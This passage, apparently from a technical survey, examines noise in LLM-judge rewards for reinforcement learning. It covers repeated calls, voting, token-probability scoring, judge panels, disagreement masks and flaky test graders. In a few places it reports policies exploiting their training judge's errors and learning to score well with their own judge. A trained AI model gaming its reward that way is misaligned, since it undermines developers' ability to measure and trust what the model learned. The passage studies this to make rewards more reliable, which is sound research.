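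One of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, always gave an unchanged plan the same score, so averaging repeated calls would have had no effect. But when one group's plan discussed the travelers in a different order, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.5. Rollouts in a training group differ in order and wording, so these differences would affect the advantages even though repeating the calls would show no variance. The plans involved conflicting wishes that are hard to weigh, and simpler tasks may be less sensitive to such changes.

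Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the variance to the judge choosing how much each traveler's satisfaction counts, since its chosen weights change from call to call. Averaging many calls would approximate the judge's usual weights, which may not be the ones the designer wanted. Setting the weights in code before grading removes both the variation in weights and the mismatch without repeated calls.

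### Averages and majority votes

Averaging can backfire in groups whose rollouts are equally good. Suppose all eight rollouts satisfy a criterion and the judge passes each of them 98% of the time. At least one wrong fail appears in 15% of groups with one call per rollout, and in 48% with four. With four calls, each wrong fail lowers the rollout's score by only a quarter of the criterion's weight, but if nothing else separates the rollouts, a single wrong fail among the 32 calls still gives its rollout the maximum penalty of −2.65.

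A majority vote of three calls avoids this because at least two of the three would have to be wrong, so only about 1% of groups would contain an error. Majority voting suits criteria with a clear answer, such as whether a reply gives the correct dose. For matters of degree, such as how clearly the reply explains a risk, the average is more useful because it distinguishes a rollout that passes 60% of the time from one that passes 90%. A training team could also skip groups whose rewards barely differ, or divide by a fixed number instead of each group's standard deviation.

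### How many calls a stable verdict needs

Yagubyan used the 50 pairwise verdicts collected for each task to estimate how many calls a majority vote needs to become stable. For each $K$, Yagubyan drew $K$ of the 50 verdicts at random 500 times and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One call matched 86.6% of the time, three calls about 90%, eleven calls 95%, and twenty calls about 97%.

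The averages combine two very different kinds of task. On the 14 tasks where the judges were most consistent, one call was enough for a 90% match and three were enough for 95%. The other 15 tasks needed 15 calls for 90%, and even 50 calls fell short of 95%. A simple calculation for a judge with two possible verdicts shows why:

| Minority share | One call matches the usual verdict | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
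| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 65% | 75% |

If a judge gives its less common verdict on an item in 40% of calls, a majority vote needs about 65 calls to have a 95% chance of matching the judge's more common verdict. If the less common verdict appears in only 10% of calls, three calls are enough.

The curve measures agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, so a judge that is consistently wrong would score 100%. The sampled verdicts also came from the same 50 that set the reference, so agreement is slightly higher than it would be with new calls.

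Yagubyan recommends at least ten calls at temperature zero for any evaluation that others should be able to reproduce. This is odd, because the reliability curve comes from calls at temperature 1.0. At temperature zero, ten calls would cost ten times as much as one and mostly return the same verdict.

Numerical scores need even more calls when the answers are close. With Yagubyan's within-item standard deviation of 0.6 points, two answers that differ by 0.36 points, GPT-4.1-mini's average gap, need about 15 calls each for their averages to fall in the right order 95% of the time. At GPT-4o-mini's average gap of 0.19 points, they need about 54 calls each.

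Averaging repeated scores for only one of the two answers being compared helps much less than averaging them for both. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) proves that averaging one answer's scores still gives the right order more often than comparing two single scores. If the true gap between the answers equals the standard deviation of the noise in a single score, two single scores give the right order 76% of the time. Averaging four scores for one answer raises this to 81%, and averaging four for each answer raises it to 92%.

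### Expected scores from verdict probabilities

If the judge answers with a single token, the team can get the average of infinitely many calls from just one. The training code replaces the sampled verdict with its expected score, computed from the token probabilities:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_v s(v)\,p(v)}{\sum_v p(v)}$$

Here $s(v)$ is the score for verdict $v$ and $p(v)$ is its probability. The denominator corrects for any probability the judge puts on tokens that aren't verdicts. Apart from rounding on the server, the expected score is the same on every call.

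When the judge reasons first, this removes only the last sampling step. Let $P$ be the probability of a pass once the judge has written a particular line of reasoning. The variance of a sampled verdict is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \mathbb{E}[P(1 - P)] + \mathrm{Var}(P)$$

Reading the probability removes the left-hand term and keeps the right-hand one. In the earlier drug-risk example, $P$ was 0.95 in 60% of calls and 0.05 in the rest. The total variance is 0.242, and the last step contributes 0.048 of it. Reading the probability therefore removes about 20% of the variance. The team still has to average calls that reason differently to reduce the rest.

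The order of the judge's output therefore matters. In most of the comparisons by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the best policy came from a judge that gave its verdict first and then explained it. They sampled the verdicts, but because no sampled reasoning comes before the verdict in this format, a team using it could read the verdict's probability instead and remove nearly all the variance with one call. Lower variance doesn't guarantee a better policy, though. The most repeatable format, a verdict with no explanation, gave the best policy in only three of the 16 settings.

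A team can get these token probabilities from any open-weight judge it runs on its own server. Zhang, Lu and colleagues, for example, use them to work out which tokens of a rollout affected the verdict, although they still sample the verdict that sets the size of the reward. *Judging the Judges* obtained them from two hosted judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had stopped returning them. A run that depends on token probabilities from a hosted judge could therefore lose its reward function.

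### Repeating only the borderline calls

Since most items get the same verdict every time, repeating every call wastes most of the money. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes giving the extra calls to the items with the noisiest scores. If the variances $\sigma_i^2$ were known, each new call would go to the item with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of calls it has already had. The number of calls per item then ends up proportional to its variance. Since the variances are unknown in practice, the method grades every item a fixed number of times and estimates each variance from the results. It deliberately estimates high so that it doesn't neglect an item whose first scores agreed by chance.

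Saha and colleagues compared adaptive and equal allocation of judge calls on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano each rated every answer 30 times on four qualities, and the researchers simulated further calls by drawing from these stored ratings. They measured the largest error among the 1,000 average scores. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the adaptive method had an error of 0.27 with 50,000 calls, while equal allocation had an error of 0.41 with 50,000 calls and 0.29 with 100,000.

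Saha and colleagues conclude that the adaptive method saves about half the calls. This is fair on average, but the method with 50,000 calls beat equal allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality and did worse in the other four.

The method is also hard to use in training. A total of 50,000 calls is 50 per answer, and the method used about 20 per answer just to estimate the variances. A training run grades each rollout once or a few times and then never grades that text again. Training also depends on the typical error rather than the largest one.

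A simpler rule is to have the judge grade each criterion twice and call it a third time only if the two verdicts disagree. This gives the same result as a majority of three calls, but with a minority share of 0.10 it needs only 2.18 calls on average. It still doubles the number of calls for clear items. If the judge answers without reasoning, the probability it assigns to its verdict can identify the borderline criteria without a second call. This fails for a judge that reasons first, which can assign a probability near 1 to whichever verdict it reaches, as in the drug-risk example.

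To reduce the variance of a weighted total, a team should divide its calls among the criteria in proportion to each one's weight times the standard deviation of its verdict. In the bicarbonate rubric, an Essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 should get about three times as many calls as an Optional one with a weight of 0.3 if the verdicts on both are evenly split.

### Sampled voting in a reward model

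The best-known test of repeated grading by one model is DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 27B. For each request, it writes its own grading principles, critiques the responses and scores each one from 1 to 10. Training rewarded it for giving the best response the highest score. To grade with several votes, the team sampled the whole process repeatedly at a temperature of 0.5, shuffled the responses each time, and added up the scores.

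The metric was how often the model picked the best response, averaged over four test sets. CLoud is an earlier design that writes a critique and then computes a score directly instead of generating it as text.

| Grader | One call at temperature 0 | One sampled call | 8 sampled calls | 32 sampled calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 69.9% | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with filtered votes | | | 72.0% | 72.8% |
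| Ordinary judge based on Gemma 2 27B | 67.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% | |
| CLoud | 68.7% | 68.5% | 68.8% | |

Eight votes scored 2.7 points higher than one sampled call, and the next 24 votes added only 0.4. A single call at temperature zero was already two points better than a single sampled call, so eight votes beat it by only 0.7 points. For the ordinary judge, eight sampled votes were slightly worse than one call at temperature zero. Weighting the ordinary judge's votes by token probability raised its score to 68.1%, so the weighting helped about as much as the repetition did.

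Voting hardly helped CLoud because its scores changed little between calls, even when its critiques changed a lot. Nearly all of its remaining errors therefore recurred from call to call.

Filtering the votes worked better than adding more of them. A second model estimated whether each critique was correct, and only the better half of the votes counted. Keeping only the best-rated critique out of 32 gave 71.5%, better than averaging all 32. Some critiques are apparently much worse than others, and a plain average gives all of them equal weight.

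Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter model performed about as well on RewardBench, one of the test sets, as a 671-billion-parameter version of the reward model. The 32 calls may well need more computation, though, because the larger model is a mixture of experts. Liu, Wang and colleagues leave the use of these models in online reinforcement learning to future work, so the results show that voting picks better responses from a fixed set but don't show whether it trains a better policy.

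### More calls, more rollouts or a stronger judge

Money for extra grading could also pay for more rollouts per prompt. With $n$ rollouts and $k$ gradings of each, the variance of the update is roughly proportional to $(Q + E/k)/n$. If a rollout costs $c_r$ to generate and train on, and one grading costs $c_j$, the total cost is $n(c_r + k c_j)$. The variance for a fixed budget is lowest at

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{E}{Q} \cdot \frac{c_r}{c_j}}$$

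The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent and that better rollouts don't have systematically larger gradients. This table uses the earlier standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07 and sets the variance with one grading to 100:

| Cost of a rollout | One grading | Two | Four | Eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as one grading | 100 | 100 | 126 | 189 |
| 10 gradings | 100 | 73 | 64 | 69 |
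| 50 gradings | 100 | 68 | 53 | 48 |

Extra gradings are a poor use of money when rollouts are cheap relative to grading, which is probably the usual case for short answers from a small policy, particularly if each rubric criterion needs a separate call. If an agent spends half an hour searching the web before writing a report, grading the report several times costs little by comparison. On a team's own server, repeated gradings also cost less than the first because the server can reuse its cached processing of the identical prompt.

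Using more rollouts also partly cancels any judge bias that varies unpredictably from rollout to rollout, which repeated calls can't do. Including the bias from the earlier example lowers the best number of gradings per rollout from about four to three when a rollout uses as much of the budget as ten gradings. Neither approach reduces a bias that consistently favors some feature, such as long replies.

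A stronger judge might reduce bias as well as noise, but it can cost much more. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o's grades cost almost nineteen times as much as GPT-4o-mini's and did not produce a better policy. A team could grade every rollout eighteen times with GPT-4o-mini for less than grading it once with GPT-4o, but the repeats would make sense only if most of the smaller judge's errors were random.

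*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) similarly finds that a well-calibrated judge doesn't have to be the most expensive one. It tests judges on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about whether sources are relevant and support the claims that cite them. On the ambiguous cases where judges disagreed, their ranking changed, and none reliably matched the human decision. A stronger model may therefore fail on the same borderline cases that make a weaker one noisy.

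No published training run appears to have compared extra judge calls with extra rollouts at equal cost, but a team can estimate its own noise share. Grading 50 groups of eight rollouts four times each takes 1,600 gradings, which would cost about $0.25 at the price *Judging the Judges* reports for GPT-4o-mini. The average variance among the four grades of each rollout estimates $E$. The variance between the rollouts' average grades estimates $Q + E/4$, so subtracting a quarter of $E$ gives an estimate of $Q$. This estimate includes any bias that differs between rollouts, which only human grades or another independent check can separate from real quality.

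## Combining different judges

Averaging the grades of two judges from different developers can reduce the mistakes that only one of them makes, which repeated calls to one judge can't do. But language models share many of their mistakes, and averaging can't reduce those.

### What a panel averages out

Suppose $K$ judges each grade a rollout once. Each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $c$. The variance of the summed errors is made up of $K$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $c\sigma^2$. Averaging divides this by $K^2$:

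$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)c\,\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{K}\right)$$

With a correlation of zero, this is the 1/K rule for independent calls. With any positive correlation, the variance never falls below $c\sigma^2$, however many judges the team adds. The table gives the remaining variance as a share of one judge's variance:

| Judges | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
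| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 47% | 67% |
| 5 | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 28% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 50% |

The same formula gives a panel's effective size, $K/(1 + (K-1)c)$, which is the number of independent judges that would have the same variance. Ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2 and to 1.8 at 0.5.

The judge in the earlier example has run-to-run noise of 0.07 and a bias that varies between rollouts by 0.05 (both standard deviations). Suppose other judges share half of the variance of that bias. Four calls to one judge then leave an error of 0.061, and one call to each of four similar judges leaves 0.053. With unlimited calls, the error falls to 0.05 for the single judge and to 0.035 for a panel in which each call goes to a different judge. Most of the benefit from the first few calls comes from reducing run-to-run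 noise, which repeated calls to one judge do equally well.

### How many errors judges share

Much of the work on panels builds on *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which proposed replacing GPT-4 as a judge with three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On three question-answering datasets, the panel's majority verdict agreed with human graders more often than GPT-4 did, at about an eighth of the cost. On one dataset, agreement corrected for chance was 0.76 for the panel and 0.63 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also ranked another version of itself second among the models it judged, while people ranked that version fourth. The panel reduced this kind of favoritism.

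However, the panel was only slightly better than its best member on two of the datasets and slightly worse on the third. GPT-4's agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when the prompt told it not to overthink, so the panel's lead over GPT-4 came partly from a prompt that suited GPT-4 badly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine judges from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, on items that 100 people had labeled. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different developers didn't solve the problem, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5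 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on this dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two others. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a team can't know which judge is best without human labels. A panel with a small effective size can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, estimates that its 21 judge configurations are worth 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge.

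More accurate judges seem to share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with a reference choice for each pair:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
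| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong models were more accurate than the mixed panel, even though the mixed panel's judges were the most independent. Low correlation is therefore a poor goal by itself. If two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a plain average beats the better judge alone only when the worse judge's error is less than 1.3 times the better judge's. With independent errors, the limit is 1.7 times.

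All these correlations come from varied benchmark items. In GRPO, the relevant correlation is between judges' errors on rollouts for the same prompt, after subtracting the leniency that applies to the whole group. None of these studies measured this correlation, and it could be higher or lower than the benchmark correlations.

### Rewording the prompt for the same model

Some teams build a panel from several prompts instead of several models. Scale, which builds AI agents for businesses, found that its judges' metrics for the same test of a student-assistant chatbot could change by 10% to 15% from one day to the next. It replaced the single judge with three that had differently worded prompts for the same task and combined their outputs, which cut the variance by at least half.

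Averaging three independent calls with one prompt would cut the variance by two-thirds, so the result doesn't show that the rewording helped. Scale measured how consistent an evaluation's scores were from day to day, which includes the effect of any changes the provider made to the model. It didn't measure whether the scores became more accurate or use them as training rewards.

Other evidence suggests that rewording the prompt does little to make a model's errors more independent. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature to 0.5, and the effective size of the panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for reasoning first lowered the effective size to 1.94. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt helped much less than a new family. Averaging over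 varied prompts can still reduce the effect of a judge's reaction to one phrasing or to a fixed order of score options.

### A panel inside the training loop

Liu and colleagues trained policies with rewards from pairs of judges. Policies trained with a single judge scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench, and the untrained policy scored 0.257. Training on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings gave a score of 0.307. This is only slightly better than Gemini alone (0.296) and well below DeepSeek alone (0.338), as one would expect when one judge is much worse than the other.

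Their method, called RaRE, adds confidence weights and a mask for disputed rollouts. The weights need token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which both returned them. For each rollout, the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 give judge $j$'s expected rating $E_j$ and the variance of that rating. The reward is a weighted average:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}_j} \qquad\qquad r = \frac{1}{5} \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_j E_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

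Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, so its weight is 1. The other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, which gives an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted rating is 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. On this scale the variance can't exceed 4, so no judge's weight falls below 0.2.

A judge can be confident in a wrong rating. In the bone-marrow example, GPT-4o-mini gave an expected rating of 4.99 to a response that contradicted the rubric. An expected rating so close to the top of the scale leaves almost no room for variance, so GPT-4o-mini's weight was at least 0.96. Using the weights alone gave a HealthBench score of 0.330, slightly below either judge's own score.

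The mask removes a rollout from the update if the judges' disagreement exceeds a threshold. Disagreement is the gap between the highest and lowest rating, divided by 4, the width of the scale. A threshold of 0.30 therefore masks any rollout on which the judges differ by more than 1.2 points. One masked response correctly chose the hormone motilin in a physiology question but didn't mention the migrating motor complex, which the rubric listed as essential. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.00 and DeepSeek rated it 2.63, a disagreement of 0.34.

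The code gives each masked rollout the average reward of the unmasked rollouts in its group. This leaves its advantage at exactly zero, and GRPO multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the policy's probability of generating rollout $y_i$, so a rollout with $A_i = 0$ does not push its own probability up or down. GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty would still apply to masked rollouts, but Liu and colleagues set it to zero.

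For example, suppose three rollouts in a group have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the two judges rate the fourth 5 and 2. A plain average would give the fourth rollout a reward of 0.7 and an advantage of +0.39. With the mask, its reward becomes 0.6 and its advantage 0, and the other three get advantages of +1.60, −0.53 and −1.07.

Masked rollouts still count towards the group's standard deviation and make it smaller. If two of eight rollouts are masked, the advantages of the other six are 15% larger than if the code had left the two out completely. The mask therefore changes which rollouts contribute to the update but doesn't make the update from a disputed group smaller.

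### Which gains exceed the uncertainty

GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and was also one of the training judges, so Liu and colleagues regraded most of the policies' answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer.

| Training reward | HealthBench score | 95% interval | Regraded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 | 0.308 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 | 0.332 |
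| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 | |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with mask | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weights only | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 | |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weights and mask | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 | 0.355 |

Only the full method has an interval entirely above those of all the single judges, and it also ranked first with the other grader. The interval for the averaged pair with the mask overlaps those of the best single judges, and its policy scored lower than DeepSeek's when GLM graded. The mask clearly improved on the plain average of the same two judges.

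The intervals measure how much the scores depend on the choice of test prompts, but they leave out differences between training runs, which may be large. On a 1,000-prompt subset, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without a mask, 0.273 when the mask removed about 2% of rollouts, 0.330 at 5%, 0.301 at 9% and 0.251 at 14%. It's hard to see why removing 2% of rollouts would lower the score when removing 5% raises it. Differences of a few hundredths between runs would explain the pattern, and the full method's gain over the best single judge was only 0.025.

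On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Liu and colleagues trained each policy five times. The full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that they say is not statistically significant. This test depends less on the judges, because each question has a known answer.

The two judges may have complemented each other. Among the single-judge policies that Liu and colleagues compared by theme, the one trained with DeepSeek was best on four of HealthBench's seven themes and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini was best on the other three. The policy trained on the combined reward beat both on all seven. When GPT-4o-mini alone set the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide what to mask, the score was 0.342, barely higher than with GPT-4o-mini and no mask.

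The panel didn't fix a weakness that every judge had. On 132 prompts describing clear medical emergencies, training with any of the five single judges or either masked pair produced policies that scored worse than the untrained model.

### Runs where the judge mattered less

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found much less sensitivity to the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-32B three times with the same prompts and rubrics, changing only the judge:

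| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The smallest judge gave the best result on two of the three measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that applying a rubric reliably matters more than a judge's general ability. Each result comes from a single run, and the spread between judges on the hard prompts (1.5 points) is about half the gain from training. The table is still good evidence that a bigger judge isn't necessarily better.

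The rubrics probably explain much of the contrast with the HealthBench runs. Zhang and colleagues rewrote vague prompts into specific scenarios and put the facts the judge needed into the criteria. For example, a criterion might require the response to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, instead of asking for a "scientifically accurate" explanation. The judge then ruled on each criterion in a separate call. Liu and colleagues' judges read the whole rubric, without its weights, and gave one rating, which left each judge much freer to weigh the criteria in its own way. A team with specific, checkable criteria may therefore gain little from a panel.

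Even with such criteria, judges differed in strictness. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. The people could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them, but not enough to explain so large a difference between the two models.

### A different judge as a check on training

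A team can also train with one judge and use another to test whether the policy really improved. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on rewards from Gemini 3 Flash. The policy's average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. With GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, the gain was 0.023, and its interval included zero.

The policy seems to have learned partly to score well with its own judge, but the evidence is weak. Rao and Callison-Burch generated new responses for the second check, so the smaller gain may come from the new samples. They had also picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the first figure. Grading the same saved responses with both judges, as Liu and colleagues did with GLM, would have isolated the effect of the judge.

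They also found that a panel can be worse than its best member. On a benchmark of 80 chatbot conversations, a majority vote of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time. Gemini alone matched 60.4%, GPT 51.0% and Llama only 19.4%.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three frontier judges from different families to audit policies trained with one judge. Stronger training judges left the policy fewer errors to exploit but did not eliminate exploitation. When the rubric omitted important kinds of failure, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. A panel can't correct such an omission if all its members use the same rubric.

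### Judges that use the scale differently

Averaging two ratings gives more influence to the judge whose ratings vary more. If one judge's rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.20 and another's have 0.05, and the two are uncorrelated, the first judge accounts for 94% of the variance of the average, so the team effectively has one judge and may not realize it. Dividing each judge's rewards by their typical spread on a fixed set of outputs would fix this. Dividing by the spread within each group is riskier, because it would amplify the noise of a judge that rates the rollouts almost the same.

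A constant difference in leniency between judges cancels out in a plain average, but it can trigger the mask. Suppose one judge rates four rollouts 5, 4, 4 and 3, and another rates them 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The judges rank the rollouts identically, but their scores always differ by 1.5 points, so a threshold of 0.30 would mask the entire group. Subtracting each judge's group average before measuring disagreement would avoid this.

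Missing replies cause a similar problem. Say a strict judge usually gives 0.5 and a lenient one 0.8. If the lenient judge's call fails for one rollout, using only the strict grade would put that rollout about 0.15 below equally good ones graded by both. As with unreadable verdicts, the code should retry the call or exclude the rollout.

### The cost of dropping disputed rollouts

The mask assumes that disputed grades are less reliable than agreed ones, and Kohli's results support this. The majority verdict of the nine judges was right on 91% of the items where they all agreed and on 63% of the rest. The mask does nothing about the 9% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong.

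However, disputed rollouts may also be the most useful for training. In four further runs by Liu and colleagues, which paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the mask removed a quarter of all rollouts, and GPT-4o-mini was nearly always the more lenient judge. Many of the masked responses probably broke a rule that GPT-4o-mini had overlooked. The mask stops the policy from earning a reward for them, but it also removes the penalty from DeepSeek's rating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the mask could discard cases where one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses. If most disputes fall on one topic, the policy will learn little about that topic, so a team should log the share of masked rollouts by type of prompt.

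Liu and colleagues stored masked rollouts and used them later in training, but saw no benefit. They didn't get more accurate grades for those rollouts, so their result is weak evidence about whether more accurate grades would help. A team could send only the disputed rollouts to a stronger judge or a person. At the price Liu and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, regrading 5% of a run's 6,400 rollouts would cost about $0.92, and regrading 25% about $4.60. Training on GPT-4o's grades produced no better a policy than training on GPT-4o-mini's, so the team should first check any tie-breaking judge against human grades on a sample of disputes.

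The two judges cost $4.46 for a full training run, including $3.47 for DeepSeek. This is about a quarter of the price of GPT-4o but 4.5 times the price of GPT-4o-mini alone. The median time to compute a batch of rewards rose from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds because the code called the judges one after the other, and parallel calls would remove most of the increase. On a team's own hardware, a second judge also needs memory for another set of weights, and it can't reuse the first judge's cached processing of the prompt, as a repeated call to the same judge can.

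Improving a single judge may sometimes take less compute than combining several. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On science questions, the policy trained with the probe had a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the larger judge. The larger judge also took 10.7 times as long to grade.

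## Comparison with graders that run tests

When a policy writes code, an execution-based grader can often replace the judge. It applies the rollout's changes to a copy of the project, runs the required tests and typically gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The same code should always earn the same reward, but some tests are flaky, so they can pass or fail on the same code. Tests on carefully checked tasks vary less from run to run than almost any judge, but unscreened tests can be about as noisy as a typical judge.

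### Why the same code can pass and fail

A test's result can depend on how busy the machine is. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) describes a test that starts a timer, sleeps for one second and requires the timer to read within 10 milliseconds of one second. It passed all 100 runs under normal conditions but failed 6 of 100 when other processes competed for the processor. Another test sends two web requests through a program that records them in the background, then checks that both records exist. It never failed under normal conditions, but under load the check often ran before the second record was ready, and the test failed 51 of 100 runs.

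Random numbers can make a test fail regardless of load. One test in the same study uses an optimizer to find the lowest point of a function with many false low points. The optimizer starts from random guesses without a fixed seed, so it sometimes gets stuck and the test fails.

A test's result can depend on the order in which tests run if one test leaves behind a file or setting that affects another. Tests that contact a website fail when the site is down, and the results of tests that install packages can change when a publisher releases a new version. Gruber and colleagues surveyed 876,186 Python tests and found that 7,571 (under 1%) were flaky, and 59% of those depended on the order. But a coding task may require hundreds of tests to pass, so one flaky test can make the whole reward unreliable.

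Time limits also make the reward depend on the machine's speed. The example code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward of 0 if the tests take longer than three seconds. A correct program that usually needs 2.8 seconds would earn 1 on a fast machine and 0 on a slightly slower one.

The noise is much larger when speed is part of the reward. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write fast programs and ranked each program's speed against human solutions. They first ran the programs on the training machines, which were also generating rollouts. Rerunning the same code there moved its rank by an average of 41.2 percentile points. They switched to a separate cluster that isolates each program and chose a ranking method whose scores moved by about 3 points between repeated measurements.

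### Rerunning 1,929 stored evaluations

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, measured how often ordinary pass-or-fail verdicts change. They used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and compares the versions by their test results. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the main data.

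The study reran 1,929 evaluations, each testing one agent version's code changes (its patch) on one task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. Each evaluation ran three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Every run used a fresh container, an isolated copy of the test environment, without network access.

Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts across the three ordinary runs, and both were on the same task, from the documentation tool Sphinx. Cutting the processor time changed the majority verdict on those two evaluations and no others. The best agent version in the archive stayed the best, but it led by 13 tasks, so a few changed verdicts could not have displaced it.

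Another 23 evaluations (1.2%) differed from the archived verdict in all six runs. Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests, and nine depended on tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach. The other seven were all on one task from the web framework Django, and Ding and colleagues could not find the cause. When one of the researchers repeated all the runs on a second machine, the Django patches failed in all 42 of their runs, though they had passed in all 42 on the first machine.

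Matching runs on the two machines disagreed in 59 of 11,574 cases, or 0.5%, which is about seven times the rate for repeated runs on one machine. The Django task accounts for 42 of the 59 disagreements. A training cluster that spreads its tests over different machines could have a disagreement rate closer to 0.5%.

Rebuilding the container images, the packaged environments in which the tests run, changed the majority verdict on 16 evaluations (0.83%). Eight of these failed every time with the old image and passed every time with the new one. The images contained different versions of the test runner pytest, but the experiment did not establish that this caused the changes.

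### Screening tasks before training

A team can look for flaky tests before training by running them several times on a known correct solution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* because their method restarts a coding agent partway through an attempt and needs the environment to behave the same way each time. They ran each task's reference solution three times, with new random seeds and shuffled test orders, and kept only the tasks whose test results were identical.

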